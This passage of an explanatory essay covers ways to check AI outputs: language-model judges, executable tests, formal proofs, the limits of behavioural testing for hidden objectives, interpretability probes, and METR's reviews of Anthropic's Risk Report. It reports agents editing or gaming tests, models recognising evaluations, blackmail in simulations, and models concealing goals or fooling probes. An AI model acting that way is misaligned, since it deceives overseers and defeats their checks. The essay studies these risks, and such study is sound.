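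Baig and colleagues used their researchers' scores to test whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They showed each model two proposals and asked which one experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other human researchers would match 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With only 92 pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

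This task is much narrower than judging in general. The proposals all concern one field, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them. Nobody carried out the research, so the labels record which proposals experts preferred, not which would have worked. The benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers with strong confidence. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Comparing a refund with a written policy is an easier task, and a team would have to measure a judge's accuracy on it separately.

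As with redundant detectors, asking several models to vote helps little if they make the same mistakes. Tan cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

A team that sends only low-scoring replies to an expert has to choose a threshold for the judge's scores. A higher threshold lowers the error rate among released replies but gives the expert more work. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen released replies and finds no error, the team can say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that at most 1% of released replies are wrong. Tan points out that such guarantees apply only to the configuration the team calibrated, so the team has to calibrate again when the supplier changes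 the model.

### Executable checks

An ordinary program can check some outputs. A compiler rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules, and a test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. These checks need few resources, usually give the same verdict every time and work regardless of who wrote the code.

They can also apply to an agent's actions. Lu and colleagues include tests of the state an agent leaves its surroundings in. For the refund agent, a program could check that the shop's database shows exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right customer, and that nothing else has changed. The program doesn't have to interpret the agent's reply, but somebody still has to work out the right amount for each test case. In Tan's study of an aircraft wing part, the AI-written geometry program had to pass 23 automatic checks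 before engineers could use it, and it passed them all on the first attempt.

A test suite covers only the inputs it contains. Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts lists, and the suite contains three lists. A function that stores the three correct answers would pass the suite but fail on every other list. An agent under pressure to pass the tests might write such a function or edit the tests. Teams can reduce this risk by keeping some tests where the agent can't read or change them. They can also generate thousands of random lists and check that each output is in order and contains the same items as the input.

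### Proving an output

A proof can extend that check from thousands of lists to every possible list. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the function, the specification and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whoever the author is, so engineers can trust a proof it accepts even if an unreliable language model wrote it.

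Such a proof verifies one output, not the model that produced it. A verified sorting function is no evidence that the model's next function will be correct, or about what else the agent did while writing the first, such as copying confidential files. Proofs about neural networks, by contrast, cover a network's behavior on every input in a given set, but they are still far from feasible for large language models.

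With a reliable checker, even a model that usually fails can be useful. If one attempt in ten yields a valid proof, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The checker rejects the 19 or so failures, so they waste only computing time. Without a checker, an agent carries its errors from one step to the next.

This approach requires a goal that can be stated formally and evidence that a program can check. Theorems, timetables with a list of constraints, and programs with precise specifications all qualify. Tan mentions programs that solve logic puzzles. When such a program reports that a puzzle has no solution, it can write out a certificate, and a separate checker, sometimes itself formally verified, can confirm that the certificate is valid. A summary of a patient's history doesn't qualify, because nobody can define formally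 what a good summary leaves out.

People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they want. Tan distinguishes whether the checker is sound from whether the formal statement matches the original requirement. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list provably meets it. Impossible assumptions cause a similar problem. It is easy to prove that every even prime greater than 2 ends in 7, because no such prime exists.

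Definitions can be misleading too. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a theorem about account balances could overlook debts. Lean also lets authors assume extra axioms or leave placeholders for missing parts of a proof, so reviewers need to confirm that the finished proof relies on neither without good reason. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so reviewing them takes far less work than checking the proof by hand. This review matters most when the same model wrote both the statement and the proof, since it may have misunderstood the task in both.

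### Can behavioural tests support what regulators ask?

Nobody knows how to write a formal statement that a language model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but conceals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments have begun to ask for evidence of such properties and that current tests can't provide it. Their argument has four premises:

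1. Laws and guidelines increasingly require evidence that advanced models have no hidden objectives, resist early steps towards a loss of human control, and have limited ability to cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers mainly supply documents and behavioural evidence, which comes from observing a model's outputs, including under attack by red teams.
3. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.
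4. Outside experts who could look for the objective inside the model generally lack access to its internal activity.

They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular capability.

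Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the third premise. After a model passes a test,

odds of a hidden objective = earlier odds × P(pass | hidden objective) / P(pass | none).

A behavioural test provides no information if deceptive models always pass it, as honest ones do. If the test would catch half of all deceptive models, passing it lowers a 10% suspicion of deception to about 5%. Passing ten independent tests of that quality would lower it to about 0.01%, but a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others. Behavioural tests are therefore useless only against a model that hides its objective perfectly. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several companies, given conflicting goals, used blackmail in simulations and could distinguish tests from real use. These models evidently didn't hide their behaviour perfectly, but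 their ability to recognise tests makes concealment more plausible.

The first premise is less well supported. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the original legal text. They describe California's SB-53 as requiring developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk and to disclose serious incidents. They infer that such a report is meaningful only if developers can establish the absence of hidden objectives. A regulator could reply that the law requires a careful process, not a proven result. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this focus on process may be partly deliberate, since regulators in other fields rely on careful processes where complete verification is impossible.

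As a remedy, they propose that laws state what behavioural evidence can establish and set different standards for claims about hidden properties. They also want outside evaluators to add three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that engineers train on the model's internal numbers to detect a concept, such as deception.
- Activation patching replaces some of these numbers with those from another input, to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour.
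- A before-and-after comparison checks whether the relevant structure appeared during safety training.

In Seth and Sankarapu's proposed pilot, an evaluator would reproduce all three in a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights secret. The evaluator or another independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the reproduction failed. The probe, for instance, would need to rank a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. They consider probes and small-scale patching feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they don't consider the full procedure feasible yet for the largest models.

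Some results are encouraging. For example, probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1% of honest ones. But the pilot accepts only claims that an evaluator can test on examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Even a successful pilot would not verify the hardest claim, that a model has no hidden objective, because that claim can't be tested on examples.

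Seth and Sankarapu themselves say the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile. A probe can detect a pattern unrelated to why the model behaves safely, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. They answer that three different methods are harder to fool than one, and that governments should demand narrower claims if the pilot fails. This is a reasonable case for running the pilot, but it implies that nobody yet knows whether the remedy works.

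Another reply is that developers can limit the harm a model could do whether or not it has a hidden objective, as a guard does for a learned controller. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls are valuable but say that laws often require an answer to a different question. The controls may matter more for preventing harm, though. Seth and Sankarapu also say their view would need substantial revision if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

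### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that risks from its own models are low. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, resembles an assurance case. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. Anthropic bases the latter claim on experience with earlier models, how the current ones were trained and an assessment of their behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

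Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had argued. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

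They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and a finding of low risk is weak evidence of safety if the methods would produce it either way. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) had already objected that a model's awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of its behaviour.

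The agreement depends on limited capability, which is temporary. A hidden objective makes little difference if a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan. Once a more capable model can carry one out, the argument has to rest on the evidence about misalignment and monitoring that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the evidence Anthropic had chosen to present. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

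METR had much greater access when it studied a related question, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but judged it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Greater access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but other experts can't check whether they would interpret the redacted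 evidence the same way.
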